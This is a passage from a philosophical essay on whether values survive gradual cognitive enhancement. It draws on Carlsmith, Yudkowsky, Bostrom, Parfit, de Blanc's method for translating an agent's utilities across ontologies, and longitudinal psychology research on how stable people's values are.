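In Carlsmith's example of a clear mistake, Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but Doggo is a simple robot built by mischievous aliens and isn't conscious. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo's happiness. His mistake resembles Fred's about the diamond. Alfred would still care about the happiness of creatures that can feel, as he does now, but taking Doggo to the park never made any such creature happier.

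We might conclude that a change of mind corrects a mistake when the old choice failed to serve something the person had cared about all along. The result of this test depends on how we describe what Alfred cared about. If he had come to love Doggo in particular, whatever Doggo was, his new indifference would be a loss rather than a correction.

Carlsmith gives a harder example, a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. It contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. You think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that reading it would convert you too. Afterwards you would say that it had shown you a more compelling way to live, but your present self may regard it as brainwashing.

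The test that worked for Alfred counts this as a change of value. Nothing you cared about beforehand makes your altruism a failure, unless you had been helping people only because you expected it to make you happy. Your approval afterwards doesn't settle the matter, because a successful brainwasher could produce the same approval. Carlsmith also considers whether we should distrust an influence that would have worked whatever its content, as a hypnotic pattern of pixels might. This standard wouldn't rule out the novel, which works because of what it contains. It would also cast doubt on ordinary attachments, since most people would have become attached to a different home town if they had grown up there.

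Even so, treating every change of value as damage may go too far. In Bostrom's example, someone who doesn't particularly like children decides to have one, and expects to come to value the child for its own sake. The altruist can also foresee gaining a new value but is dismayed by the prospect, while the future parent welcomes or at least accepts it. Ana at thirty could likewise accept some changes of value in advance, but only those she could foresee.

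Yudkowsky's case of Fred lies somewhere in between. Fred plans to kill Steve, but would give up the plan if he hated Steve less. He hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. In Yudkowsky's imagined extrapolation, his wish to be free of hatred grows stronger over the years, even after he realises that such beings are a myth.

This correction has two parts, though Yudkowsky treats it as one. The first is to tell Fred, truthfully, that he hates Steve and that his talk of protecting others is an excuse. This corrects a mistake about his motives without removing anything he cares about, and it may be enough to make him drop the plan if he takes seriously his own belief that hatred never justifies killing. The second is to reduce his hatred. This changes what he wants, so it isn't a factual correction, even though Fred would approve of it.

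Carlsmith questions whether such approval should decide the matter. He imagines Harriet, who has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, but wishes she didn't. Most of us want the wish to prevail, but both are desires, and Carlsmith asks why one should prevail just because it is about the other. Suppose a different Fred grew up believing that mercy is weakness, and wishes he didn't feel pity for his enemies. If people's wishes about their own desires always prevail, then removing his pity also counts as helping him to be himself. Anyone who accepts the first Fred's improvement and rejects the second's is relying on more than what each Fred wishes he were like, perhaps on the view that hatred is bad and pity is good.

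Enhancement could easily involve steps of both kinds. A treatment that helps Ana notice that envy sometimes makes her blunt with her brother leaves her to decide what to do with that knowledge, but one that removes the envy makes part of that decision for her.

### When the concepts change

All these cases assume that the person can still say what they valued, but a change of concepts can make that impossible. *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. If they had organised their life around doing God's will, they can't go on doing it with better information, because they no longer believe that God's will exists. They have to work out what to care about in terms of their new view of the world.

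Most changes in people's beliefs about what exists are much less disruptive. Someone who learns in a physics lesson that tables are mostly empty space still puts plates on them and still likes the one their grandmother left them. But it's hard to explain how people keep their values through such a change, and a machine with an explicit goal would need a procedure for doing so.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is about such a procedure. De Blanc uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of what the world contains. Suppose a machine trained in classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine then adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer has a definite meaning.

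One way around the problem is to define the goal by the agent's inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfying because builders care about what the machine does to the world, and its inputs are only a stand-in for that. It would be like asking Ana to value feeling that people are honest with her instead of their honesty.

His alternative is to translate. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world enters some state, and the agent receives a signal that depends on that state. For each action x, a matrix T gives the probability of moving from each state to every other. A matrix A gives the probability of each signal in each state. The old model has T₀ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ and A₁. Both have the same possible actions and signals.

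The translation uses two maps. The first, φ, takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The second goes in the other direction, and de Blanc calls it φ⁻¹, though it need not be an exact inverse. He wants the maps to let each model simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, for instance, we should be able to translate the present state into the old model, work out the result there, and translate it back.

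To measure how badly this fails, de Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a true probability distribution with an approximation. For each outcome, we multiply the true probability by the logarithm of the true probability divided by the approximate one, and then add up the results. The total is zero if the two distributions match, and it is large if the approximation makes a common outcome look very unlikely. Writing D(P‖Q) for the total divergence over all the columns of two matrices, with P as the true one, we choose the two maps to minimise

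Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The first two terms measure how well the old model predicts the new model's movements and signals. The last two do the same in the other direction. (This follows de Blanc's explanation in words. His printed formula has an extra map in each signal term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices.)

Finally, the agent carries over its old utilities. The utility of a new state is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the old states that φ maps it to.

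De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The program started from random maps between the two corridors and improved them in small steps. It found several maps that no small step could improve. The best of ten runs matched the ends of the two corridors, and matched the new middle square about equally to the two old inner squares. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If the four old squares had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the same map would have made the five new ones worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

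### Two states become three

A smaller case, with invented numbers, shows where the method leaves something undecided. Suppose a machine monitors a printed statement. In its old model, the statement is either honest, with utility 1, or dishonest, with utility 0. The machine can only wait, and waiting doesn't change the statement. Its only signals come from a fact-checker, who objects to 10 per cent of honest statements and 90 per cent of dishonest ones.

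The machine then adopts a model with three states: truthful, misleading and false. A misleading statement is literally true, but its author chose the words to deceive. The fact-checker checks only whether the words are true, so objects to 10 per cent of truthful statements, 10 per cent of misleading ones and 90 per cent of false ones.

If we translate a new state into the old model, wait, and translate back, we should end up where we started. But the old model has only two states and the new one has three, so at best two new states share an old one. Translating back then recovers each of those two correctly only half the time. Each adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the quantity we are minimising, so the total can't be less than about 1.39, whichever two states share.

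The signals determine which two it should be. If truthful and misleading both go to honest, the old model predicts the fact-checker's objections perfectly, and the total stays at 1.39. If misleading goes to dishonest instead, the old model predicts objections to 90 per cent of misleading statements when the true figure is 10 per cent, and the total rises to about 3.5. The best map is therefore

φ = (1 1 0 / 0 0 1),

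where the columns stand for truthful, misleading and false, and the rows for honest and dishonest. Carrying over the old utilities makes a misleading statement worth 1, the same as a truthful one.

Now suppose the machine's signals had come from a complaints desk instead of the fact-checker. Readers complain about 10 per cent of truthful statements, 90 per cent of misleading ones and 90 per cent of false ones. Under the old model, readers again complain about 10 per cent of honest statements and 90 per cent of dishonest ones. The same calculation now groups misleading statements with false ones, so a misleading statement has a value of zero.

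| New state | Utility with the fact-checker | Utility with the complaints desk |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 1 | 1 |
| Misleading | 1 | 0 |
| False | 0 | 0 |

The old utilities and the new concepts are the same in both columns. The results differ because the map depends only on how well each model predicts the other, and the two sources of signals sort the statements differently. The calculation does not consider whether a misleading statement is the kind of thing the machine's owners wanted to prevent. If the fact-checker objected to exactly half of the misleading statements, two maps would tie for best, one giving a misleading statement a value of about 0.9 and the other about 0.1. The machine would then need some other basis for choosing between these nearly opposite values.

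The averaging also means that no new state can be worth more than the best old one. If Ana's values had to pass through such a map, nothing she discovered at 130 could matter more than the best thing she could conceive of at thirty. This would protect her from strange new enthusiasms, but it would also exclude the new goods that Bostrom hopes a posthuman life would contain.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. He leaves open what to do when an agent gets new senses or when the length of its time steps changes. Both could happen to someone whose treatments sharpen her perception and speed up her thinking. Taylor finds current solutions of this kind unsatisfying and doubts that a satisfactory one exists. Even a perfect method would need a utility function to translate, which is easy to supply for a robot like Clippy but hard for Ana.

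Unlike the machine, Ana at thirty already has reactions that her definition of honesty doesn't capture. Suppose she defines an honest remark as one that contains nothing false, then hears about a salesman who deceives people by saying only true things. She may see at once that this is what she has always hated about lying. If so, an older Ana who condemns such salesmen is still applying the younger Ana's value, with a better definition. But the younger Ana may have no reaction to the salesman, or may give different answers on different days. Then the older Ana's verdict is a new decision about what honesty requires, and she can't claim that her younger self had already made it.

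## Growing older compared with growing more intelligent

Premise 1 of the argument from gradual change is that ageing leaves a person's values intact enough for the later self to speak for the earlier one. Premise 2 is that a small gain in intelligence changes a person no more than ageing does. Psychologists have tracked how values change in thousands of adults, which helps in assessing premise 1. Nobody has had a century of treatments like Ana's, so the evidence on premise 2 is indirect.

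### How long values last

Suppose researchers ask a thousand thirty-year-olds how important honesty is to them, and ask them again ten years later. If everyone's rating rises by one point, the average changes, but whoever cared most at thirty still cares most at forty. If half the ratings rise by a point and the other half fall by a point, the average stays the same but the order changes. Psychologists use the term rank-order stability for how well people keep their positions relative to one another. They measure it with a correlation, where 1 means people kept their positions exactly and 0 means the old positions don't help to predict the new ones.

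Ana could lose her values in either case. If she and all her contemporaries came to care much less about honesty, her position among them would not change, but her younger self would still have reason to complain.

Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, studied a national sample of 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 over three years. They sorted values into four broad groups: the welfare of others, tradition and security, independence and openness to change, and status and power. People's priorities were highly stable. The exception was the importance women gave to tradition and security, which was most stable at fifty and less stable afterwards.

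Smallenbroek and Stanciu's *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* reports that respondents' average ratings fell over three years for all four groups of values, including those covering tradition and the welfare of others. Older respondents cared more about both than younger ones did, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people come to care more about them with age. Older people may belong to a generation that always cared more about tradition. And someone who rates everything a little lower than before may still have the same priorities.

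Smallenbroek and Stanciu dealt with this second problem in their own study by subtracting each person's average rating from that person's rating of each value. They used a Dutch panel whose members rated 34 items, such as "equality" and "an exciting life", on a scale from 1 to 7. The sample contained 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, who answered about three times on average between 2008 and 2019.

The average changes were small. The largest was in universalism, a group of values made up of a world at peace, freedom and equality. Its importance rose by about 0.02 standard deviations a year (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely people differ). At that rate, it would rise by less than half a standard deviation in twenty years. Stimulation and achievement became slightly less important. Benevolence, which included honesty in an item worded "sincere and truthful", showed no reliable average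 change.

Smallenbroek and Stanciu also found that only about half of the variation in their data was between different people. The other half was within the same people at different times. That half includes lasting change, which would count against premise 1, but also anything else that might make someone choose a 5 one year and a 6 the next, such as mood or haste. When the model allowed each person a steady trend of their own, differences between these trends accounted for only about 1 to 2.4 per cent of the variation. A change that later reversed itself might not show up in that figure, but it would also weaken Ana's claim less.

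In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times, four years apart. The correlations measuring rank-order stability averaged 0.69 over the first interval and 0.77 over the second. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.77 means that about 78 of every 100 pairs of people are still in the same order four years later, compared with 50 by chance.

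Some of the apparent change in values is again measurement noise. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite an average correlation of 0.75 between measurements taken six weeks apart, and few people's values can have changed much in that time. They also cite a lower average, 0.56, over one to two years. That figure comes from two studies that they mention elsewhere as evidence that migration and raising children can change people's values, so it may not be typical of years without such events.

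Longer studies also show that adults' values keep changing, though more slowly than in youth. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used an 18-year German panel of highly educated peace activists and a 26-year panel representative of the German population. Status and power gradually mattered less to people, while tradition, security and the welfare of others mattered more. These changes became smaller with age.

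The details are less certain than the general picture. Leijen and colleagues used the same Dutch panel for *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, but included only the 1,599 people who answered every survey. Like Smallenbroek and Stanciu, they found that universalism rose and stimulation fell in most age groups, but their results differed in showing that self-direction rose and achievement held steady. People who answer the same survey for twelve years may not be typical, and the two teams also built their scales differently.

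So most adults probably have much the same priorities as they had five or ten years ago. This partly supports premise 1, but a correlation of 0.77 is possible even if a few people's priorities have reversed. These studies also compare ratings, and don't test whether anyone could correctly say what their earlier self would have wanted.

### Expecting to stay the same

People may expect their values to be even more stable than they turn out to be. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 how important each of ten values was to them. Some also answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared the predictions of, for example, thirty-year-olds with the memories of forty-year-olds, so that both covered the same decade of life. People predicted less change than those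 ten years older remembered. The gap was smaller among older people but still present in those over fifty.

The younger people may have been underestimating how much they would change, or the older people may have been exaggerating how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality, where they had found a similar gap, using a separate survey that had measured 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where a higher number means less change, the actual figure was 0.52, compared with 0.51 for the people who looked back and 0.65 for those who looked ahead. So people seemed to remember past change about accurately but underestimate future change.

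Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, points out that the two surveys used different questionnaires, and that nobody followed the people who made predictions to see whether they were right. For values, the researchers didn't make even this indirect comparison. Values look fairly stable in the long panels, so people looking back may well have overestimated how much theirs had changed.

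Berreby reports another objection, from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. If you have a 40 per cent chance of changing each of five favourites over the next decade (your music, food, hobby, holiday and best friend), the best guess about each is that it will stay the same, so you would be right to predict no change five times. But if the chances are independent, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one favourite will change. You could know this and still look as if you expected to stay the same. A similar problem affects values, because someone who expects to change but doesn't know in which direction may do best to predict their present rating.

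Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to rule this out by asking another 1,163 people only how much they had changed "as a person" over the past ten years, or would change over the next ten. The gap remained, which makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to uncertainty about direction, although the question wasn't specifically about values.

If the illusion is real, Ana at thirty is likely to overestimate how similar she will be at fifty, even without any treatment. Because she assumes her older self will want what she wants now, she might sign a form that lets her older self decide everything. Her signature would then be poor evidence that ageing preserves her values, since she would have signed either way.

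### Intelligence, choices and beliefs

If more intelligent people differed from other people in what they want, that would be some reason to expect Ana's treatments to change what she wants. Economists have looked for such differences in attitudes to risk and delay.

In *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2010) tested roughly 1,000 randomly chosen German adults at home. Participants took two short cognitive tests and made choices about real money, some involving risk and others a wait of up to a year. Those who did worse on the tests tended to be more cautious about risk and less patient, even after the researchers allowed for education, income and difficulty in borrowing.

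This may not mean that Ana would become bolder and more patient, because a person who finds the choices confusing may make mistakes that look like caution. Suppose people make five choices between a sure payment and a coin toss for €100 or nothing, which is worth €50 on average. If the sure payments are €10, €20, €30, €40 and €60, someone who is indifferent to risk takes only the €60. Someone who chooses at random takes the sure payment two or three times, and so looks cautious. If the sure payments are €40, €60, €70, €80 and €90, the person who is indifferent to risk takes four of them, while the random chooser still takes two or three and so looks bold.

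Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) used this effect in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability: Preferences or Noise?* They gave a large sample of the general Danish population different sets of choices, where random answers would make people look cautious in one set and bold in another. Less able people seemed more cautious in the first set and bolder in the second. They concluded that cognitive ability is related to how randomly people choose, not to how they feel about risk.

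This is good news for Ana, at least about risk. If less able people differ mostly in making more mistakes, a gain in ability might leave her attitude to risk unchanged and help her to act on it. The Danish result doesn't settle the question of patience. But even with patience, the German participants who preferred to wait may have done so because they noticed that the larger payment was a better return than any bank would give them, rather than because they cared more about the future.

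Political beliefs are closer to what most people mean by values. Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment*, studied over 300 biological and adoptive families. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, in this case performance on cognitive tests or years of education. Siblings inherit different variants largely by chance, so if their beliefs differ along with their scores, the cause can't be their parents' income or the town where the family lived. Within families, higher scores predicted more socially liberal and less authoritarian beliefs.

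Comparing siblings gives better evidence of an effect of intelligence than comparing strangers, but the effect could be indirect. The sibling with the higher score may go to university and pick up the opinions common there. In a country where universities taught obedience to the government, the same genes might lead to more authoritarian beliefs. A liberal sister and an authoritarian brother may also both want their neighbours to be safe but disagree about how to protect them.

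These studies compared people whose abilities were almost all within the normal range, and none of them made anyone more intelligent. A pattern within that range is weak evidence of what happens far beyond it. We couldn't learn what someone would do with infrared vision by comparing people who need glasses with people who don't. If the effect of improving one person resembles the difference between two people, Ana may be able to learn something from the studies about her first few treatments, but very little about her hundredth.

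### What enhancement changes that ageing doesn't

Ageing and enhancement also have different causes. According to *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Schwartz lists three possible sources of change in adults' values: events in society such as wars and pandemics, the physical decline that comes with age, and events in a person's own life such as marriage or retirement. A gain in reasoning power isn't among them. Evidence that adults' values change slowly therefore shows the effects of these three sources, but not the effects of treatments like Ana's.

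Ana will also go through the ordinary events of life while she is having the treatments. Suppose premise 2 is true and each treatment changes her exactly as much as a normal year does. If the effects simply add up, she is changing twice as fast as her untreated friends, and by fifty she has changed as much as they will have by seventy. The clinic could also treat her every month, since premise 2 limits the size of each step but not the number of steps in a year, whereas people grow older at a fixed rate.

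Pace matters partly because people need time to notice how they have changed. After a month, Ana may know only that crosswords have become easier, but after a year that included a family Christmas, a few quarrels and a holiday, she has a fair idea of whether she has become colder or more impatient.

Another difference is that a treatment may improve some faculties and leave others as they were. Yudkowsky has argued that this makes enhancing a human brain much harder than it sounds. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so we can't assume that the brain would still work if somebody enlarged one part. Even if one change succeeds, each later change has to work in a brain already altered by the earlier ones.

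Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, a condition caused by a missing part of chromosome 7. Children with it are extremely sociable and don't show the usual fear of strangers. They often talk well but may be unable to solve simple problems about shapes. He takes his explanation from Terrence Deacon's book *The Symbolic Species*. The rear of the cortex is smaller than usual while the frontal lobes are roughly normal, so signals from the frontal lobes, including some social emotions, have more influence than they should.

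If Deacon is right, changing the proportions of a brain can change how much a person cares about company, even if no part of the brain grows. Alternatively, people with the syndrome may talk well because they practise what they are able to do. But practice doesn't easily explain why a small child with the syndrome would be unafraid of strangers.

Something similar could happen to Ana, less dramatically. Her treatments improve her memory and reasoning, but suppose they don't improve her ability to let things go. When she was thirty, she would forgive her brother within a week, mostly because she forgot what he had said. At sixty she remembers every unkind remark he has made in thirty years and can explain how each one follows from the last. She has become unforgiving, although nobody altered her values.

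Ordinary ageing is also uneven. A woman of seventy may have a larger vocabulary than she had at thirty but a worse memory for names. But billions of people have grown old, so families know roughly what to expect, whereas Ana might have a combination of faculties that nobody has had before.

One answer to Yudkowsky is that some improvements may be easier than evolution's failure to make them would suggest. A bigger brain had drawbacks for our ancestors because food was scarce and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, but cheap food and Caesarean sections have greatly reduced those drawbacks. Engineers might also avoid lopsided growth by improving everything in proportion, for example by making the whole brain run faster. Even that could cause trouble, because the brain learns which events go together partly from the time between them, and events outside it would not speed up. Yudkowsky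 himself favours enhancement. He thinks an artificial intelligence with a detailed understanding of the brain could alter one part while adjusting all the others that depend on it.

He argues from how brains are built and has no measurements of what enhancement does to values. But his argument is a serious problem for premise 2, which assumes that a small gain in intelligence has a small effect on the rest of the person. If the parts of a brain depend on one another as closely as he thinks, a small gain in one part could have a large effect on the others.

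People also have to design a treatment and decide that Ana will have it. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2023) discusses technologies that improve people's thinking, and several of the concerns it raises are about who is in charge. A company could program an advisory device to nudge its users towards whatever suits the company. Soldiers might have to accept brain implants because their superiors ordered it. Military planners have reportedly considered using such implants to regulate fear. A soldier who no longer feels fear may take very different risks, and it would be odd to treat that change as part of growing older.

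Erler and Müller distinguish enhancements from tools such as a calculator, which gives you the right answer without making you better at arithmetic. Some philosophers have proposed a computerised moral adviser that would be a tool in this sense. It would start from the values a person states and work out what follows from them, which is closer to extrapolation than to Ana's treatments. It could still mislead her, but it could help her without changing what she cares about.

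People can choose whether to be enhanced but not whether to grow older, so becoming enhanced can break a promise in a way that ageing can't. Bostrom imagines a Mr Bloggs who is so devoted to his wife that he never wants to go against her most important wishes, one of which is that he not become posthuman. Becoming posthuman might then be bad for him on the whole, even if it would let him understand more and live longer in good health. Bostrom regards this as a special case, and most people have made no such commitment.

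Finally, people grow older alongside others their age. Smallenbroek and Stanciu explain their results with the theory that adults' values change largely because people take on new roles, such as worker, partner or parent. Many of Ana's friends take on these roles at about the same age as she does. If she becomes obsessed with money after her first child is born, they know what she is going through and can tell her that the obsession has gone too far.

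If only Ana has the treatments, her friends may be unable to follow her reasoning after a few decades. She may spend more and more time with other enhanced people, who didn't know her at thirty and can't tell her what has changed. If everyone has the treatments, her old friends can keep up with her, but they may all drift in the same direction, and then nobody will notice. A survey would find high rank-order stability, because each of them would have kept the same position relative to the others.

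### Growing up

Growing up is the best example of a large gain in ability that nearly everyone welcomes. The bioethicist Walter Glannon argues that a life of 200 years would be undesirable because memories and plans couldn't connect its distant parts. Bostrom replies that the same reasoning would make it undesirable for a small child to grow up. Adults don't remember being small children, and small children don't plan decades ahead.

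He adds that if people normally went on to become posthuman, we would consider it a misfortune to stop at our present level, just as we now consider it a misfortune if a child never develops an adult's abilities. Growing up also brings losses. Most adults can no longer learn a new language without an accent, but few of them regard this as a reason to have stayed a child.

Childhood also has several of the features that seemed to set enhancement apart. Children's abilities grow quickly and unevenly, so a boy of ten may beat his grandfather at chess but be unable to get ready for school on time. Parents and teachers direct much of the change, often against the child's wishes. If these features are acceptable in childhood, they can't by themselves make enhancement objectionable.

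Yudkowsky's argument gives us one reason to treat growing older and growing more intelligent differently. Growing from child to adult is the change the brain is adapted for, and every healthy adult has gone through it. A child also grows up alongside other children and near adults who can say what adulthood is like. The first person to have a hundred treatments would have no one who could describe the result from experience.

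But the more important problem for premise 2 is that values change along the way. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid to late adolescence* reports correlations over three years of 0.30 to 0.56, depending on the value. The table compares these with the results of Vecchione and colleagues. The last column again assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

| Group | Time between surveys | Correlation | Pairs of people still in the same order |
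|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56 | 60% to 69% |
| People in their twenties, first interval | 4 years | 0.69 | 74% |
| People in their twenties, second interval | 4 years | 0.77 | 78% |

The adolescents' questionnaire divided values into 19 narrower kinds, which may have lowered their figures, so the comparison is rough. Another study, *Value development during adolescence*, surveyed 520 Jewish and Arab Israelis four times, a year apart, starting at an average age of nearly fourteen. Their values became more stable as they got older. They also came to care more about power and less about tradition, and ranked their values in a different order from adults.

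People's values therefore seem to change faster while they are growing up than later. Greater intelligence may not be the cause, since teenagers also go through puberty, change schools, fall in love and begin to live away from their parents. But childhood can't show that a person can gain a great deal of ability and keep their original values, because most people don't keep them. Bostrom doesn't need childhood to show this, because he asks whether becoming posthuman could be good for someone, and a change can be good for a person even if it gives them new values.

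We let adults make decisions that affect the children they used to be, but an adult can do this without speaking for the child. Suppose that Ana kept a diary at eight and wrote on the cover that nobody must ever read it. At thirty she reads a page aloud at her brother's wedding. Few people would say that she had betrayed the eight-year-old. She reads it because the diary is hers and she no longer minds. She isn't claiming that the child would have agreed, and she may remember enough to know that the child would have been furious.

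An adult can sometimes speak for the child she once was. At thirty, Ana tells her parents that she refused to go to school at eight because she was afraid of a teacher, not because she was lazy. She didn't know how to explain this at the time, but her greater ability now lets her put the child's fear into words. She has to remember the fear accurately, but she doesn't have to share it or anything else the child cared about.

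Ana at 130 could treat her later diaries either way. She could say that at thirty she was afraid of hurting her mother, that her mother is long dead, and that the reason for secrecy has gone. If she remembers this correctly, she is doing for the woman of thirty what that woman did for the frightened child. Or she could say that the diaries are hers and that she no longer minds, as she did at the wedding. The comparison with childhood is weaker then. Ana's parents could overrule many of her wishes when she was eight because she was too young to judge for herself, but at thirty she was a competent adult and nobody could have overruled her about her own diaries.

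## Long series of small enhancements

Premise 3 of the argument from gradual change is that what survives each small step survives the whole series. The premise fails for memory. In Reid's example, the officer remembers being the boy, and the general remembers being the officer but has forgotten being the boy. Whether the premise holds for values depends on what we mean by keeping them.

Premises 1 and 2 imply only that Ana's values at each stage are close enough to those at the stage before. It doesn't follow that her values after a hundred treatments are close enough to her original ones, because closeness isn't transitive. A hundred treatments would leave her values exactly as they were if each treatment did, since exact sameness is transitive.

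Suppose we could score how much Ana cares about honesty, on a scale where zero means not at all and there is no upper limit. At age thirty she scores 100. Suppose also that two scores are close enough if they differ by at most two points. Then 100 is close enough to 98, and 98 to 96, but 100 is not close enough to 96.

The argument sounds better than it is because "keeps her values" can mean two things. We call one treatment harmless if it leaves her values roughly similar, but when we join a hundred treatments together, we reason as if each had left her values exactly the same.

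### The heap and the combined spectrum

A defender of premise 3 might object that nobody's values have a precise two-point limit. It is hard to believe that a single treatment, whose effects nobody notices, could make Ana lose her values. So if she has kept them after some number of treatments, she has kept them after one more. If we start with Ana at thirty and repeat this reasoning a hundred times, we again conclude that Ana at 130 has kept her values.

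This has the same form as the paradox of the heap. A single grain isn't a heap, so something must be wrong with the claim that removing one grain never makes a difference, even though nobody can say which grain matters. Some philosophers hold that the claim is slightly less than true each time, and that these small errors add up. Others hold that there is a sharp boundary we can't locate. On either view, a claim that seems safe to apply once may not be safe to apply a hundred times in a row.

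The paradox doesn't show that Ana has lost her values, because a hundred small changes can add up to a large change or to none. It also doesn't support the view that the first treatment already destroys them. Suppose that Ana at 130 has clearly lost her values. If no single treatment makes the difference, she had already lost them after 99 treatments, after 98, and so on back to the first. But the same reasoning would prove that anyone can lose their values just by growing one year older, so it doesn't give us a reason to blame the first treatment.

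Parfit used a series of this kind to think about identity. In his Combined Spectrum, he imagines a range of possible operations on himself. In the first, the surgeons change nothing. In the next, they replace a few of his cells, so that the person who wakes up is almost exactly like him but slightly resembles Greta Garbo at thirty. Each later operation replaces more cells and makes the result more like Garbo. In the last, the surgeons destroy his brain and body and build an exact copy of Garbo out of new matter.

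Parfit is still himself after the first operation but not after the last. He finds it hard to believe that a few cells somewhere in between decide whether he lives or dies. He concludes that in the middle cases the question "Would that person be me?" has no further answer once we know how many of his cells and characteristics remain. Similarly, there may be no single treatment at which Ana loses her values, and for many years it may be neither true nor false that she has kept them, but she can still clearly have lost them by the end. As Carlsmith points out in *On the limits of idealized values*, some people really are bald, although nobody can say exactly who counts as bald.

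Parfit's spectrum also differs from Ana's century in that every operation starts from the same man, so we naturally compare each result with Parfit. Ana and her friends usually compare her with the woman she was last year, and she could pass that comparison every time.

### A point a year

Suppose each treatment changes Ana's honesty score by one point, and at every stage she would object if her score had changed by more than two points since the previous stage. She never objects, because no single change is that large. Her final score depends on the direction of the changes.

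If each move is equally likely to go up or down, most of them cancel out. The typical distance from the starting point is the square root of the number of moves, so after a hundred treatments she is about ten points from where she began. If every move goes down, she loses all 100 points and no longer cares about honesty at all. A slight bias is enough to make a large difference over time, as the table shows. (The typical distance here is the square root of the average squared distance.)

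| Chance that a move goes down | Typical distance after 25 treatments | Typical distance after 100 treatments |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 10 points |
| 60% | 7 points | 22 points |
| 100% | 25 points | 100 points |

Even with no bias, Ana at thirty might not be satisfied with the result, because there is about a 76 per cent chance that the final score differs from hers by more than the two points she would tolerate between neighbouring stages.

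Treatments of the same kind seem likely to change a person's values in the same direction. Ordinary events might make Ana more honest one year and less honest the next. But if a better memory weakens her dislike of lying by making lies easier to keep track of, each of a hundred improvements to her memory would probably weaken it further. Nobody has measured such effects, so we don't know which row of the table is closest to the truth.

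A series can also keep to one direction because the person has a reason to go further at each stage. Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, imagines a chain of selves, each more altruistic than the last, until their altruism extends to rocks. One comment on it is that only the last transition is outright wrong, because there seem to be reasons for all the others. Another is that "more altruism" covers more than one direction of improvement. Someone who wanted to care more about the people they already care about might end up caring about more kinds of thing instead, without noticing the switch.

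One possible solution is to choose a stopping point at the start. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes somebody playing the computer game *Civilization* in the evening who decides to play for ten more minutes. Ten minutes later, another ten still seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep, and this goes on until sunrise. Early in the evening, the player could commit to stopping at midnight instead. Midnight is arbitrary, but it is a round number that is easy to remember and hard to argue with. At midnight, the player should then see the choice as stopping now or probably playing all night.

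Ana could promise at thirty to stop after twenty treatments. The number would be arbitrary, but the paradox of the heap suggests that any precise limit would be. After twenty treatments, though, the Ana who has to keep the promise is more intelligent than the woman who made it and may have excellent reasons for thinking it was a mistake.

### Letting each stage approve the next

Another remedy is ratification, in which one stage of a change approves another. In a comment on *On the limits of idealized values*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests that we could improve ourselves, or our model of an improved self, by "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". He reasons that a slightly improved version of us could often work out the next improvement better than we could. We would need only to find a small change that we trusted and leave the next one to the person who resulted,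 without describing the ideal person in advance.

Leaving a decision to a better-placed version of oneself works well for obvious problems. If Ana is exhausted and has an hour to decide about her diaries, she can safely leave the decision to an Ana who has slept and has a week. That Ana may know she ought to talk to her brother first, and can leave the decision to an Ana who has.

Christiano himself has several reservations. He thinks the simple version would soon lose its value, once it had fixed the most urgent and obvious problems. After that, each stage would face hard questions about which kinds of improvement are best, and eventually about what is good. Even the early choices depend on values, because a person has conflicting desires, and different improvements might balance them differently. He points out that this is easier to see in a group, where the first steps towards a better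 arrangement can shift the balance of power. The steps could also be mistaken. Carlsmith replied that he would be willing to defer to such a process over his present self, including on how to continue it.

Ana wants both privacy and her family's trust, and the first treatment could shift the balance between these desires. If it improved her ability to imagine other people's feelings, it might strengthen her desire for their trust. The changed Ana would then choose the next treatment. If she chose another of the same kind, privacy would have less and less influence on her decisions, although nobody had decided that it mattered less.

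Taking small steps would protect Ana from one large, unwelcome change. If a treatment would take 15 points off her score for honesty, the Ana about to have it would refuse. But small steps would not protect her from losing a point a year, since each Ana would approve a one-point loss from her own current score. More generally, trust is not transitive. You may trust your doctor's judgment, and your doctor may trust a stockbroker's, but you needn't trust the stockbroker's.

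### Armstrong's chain

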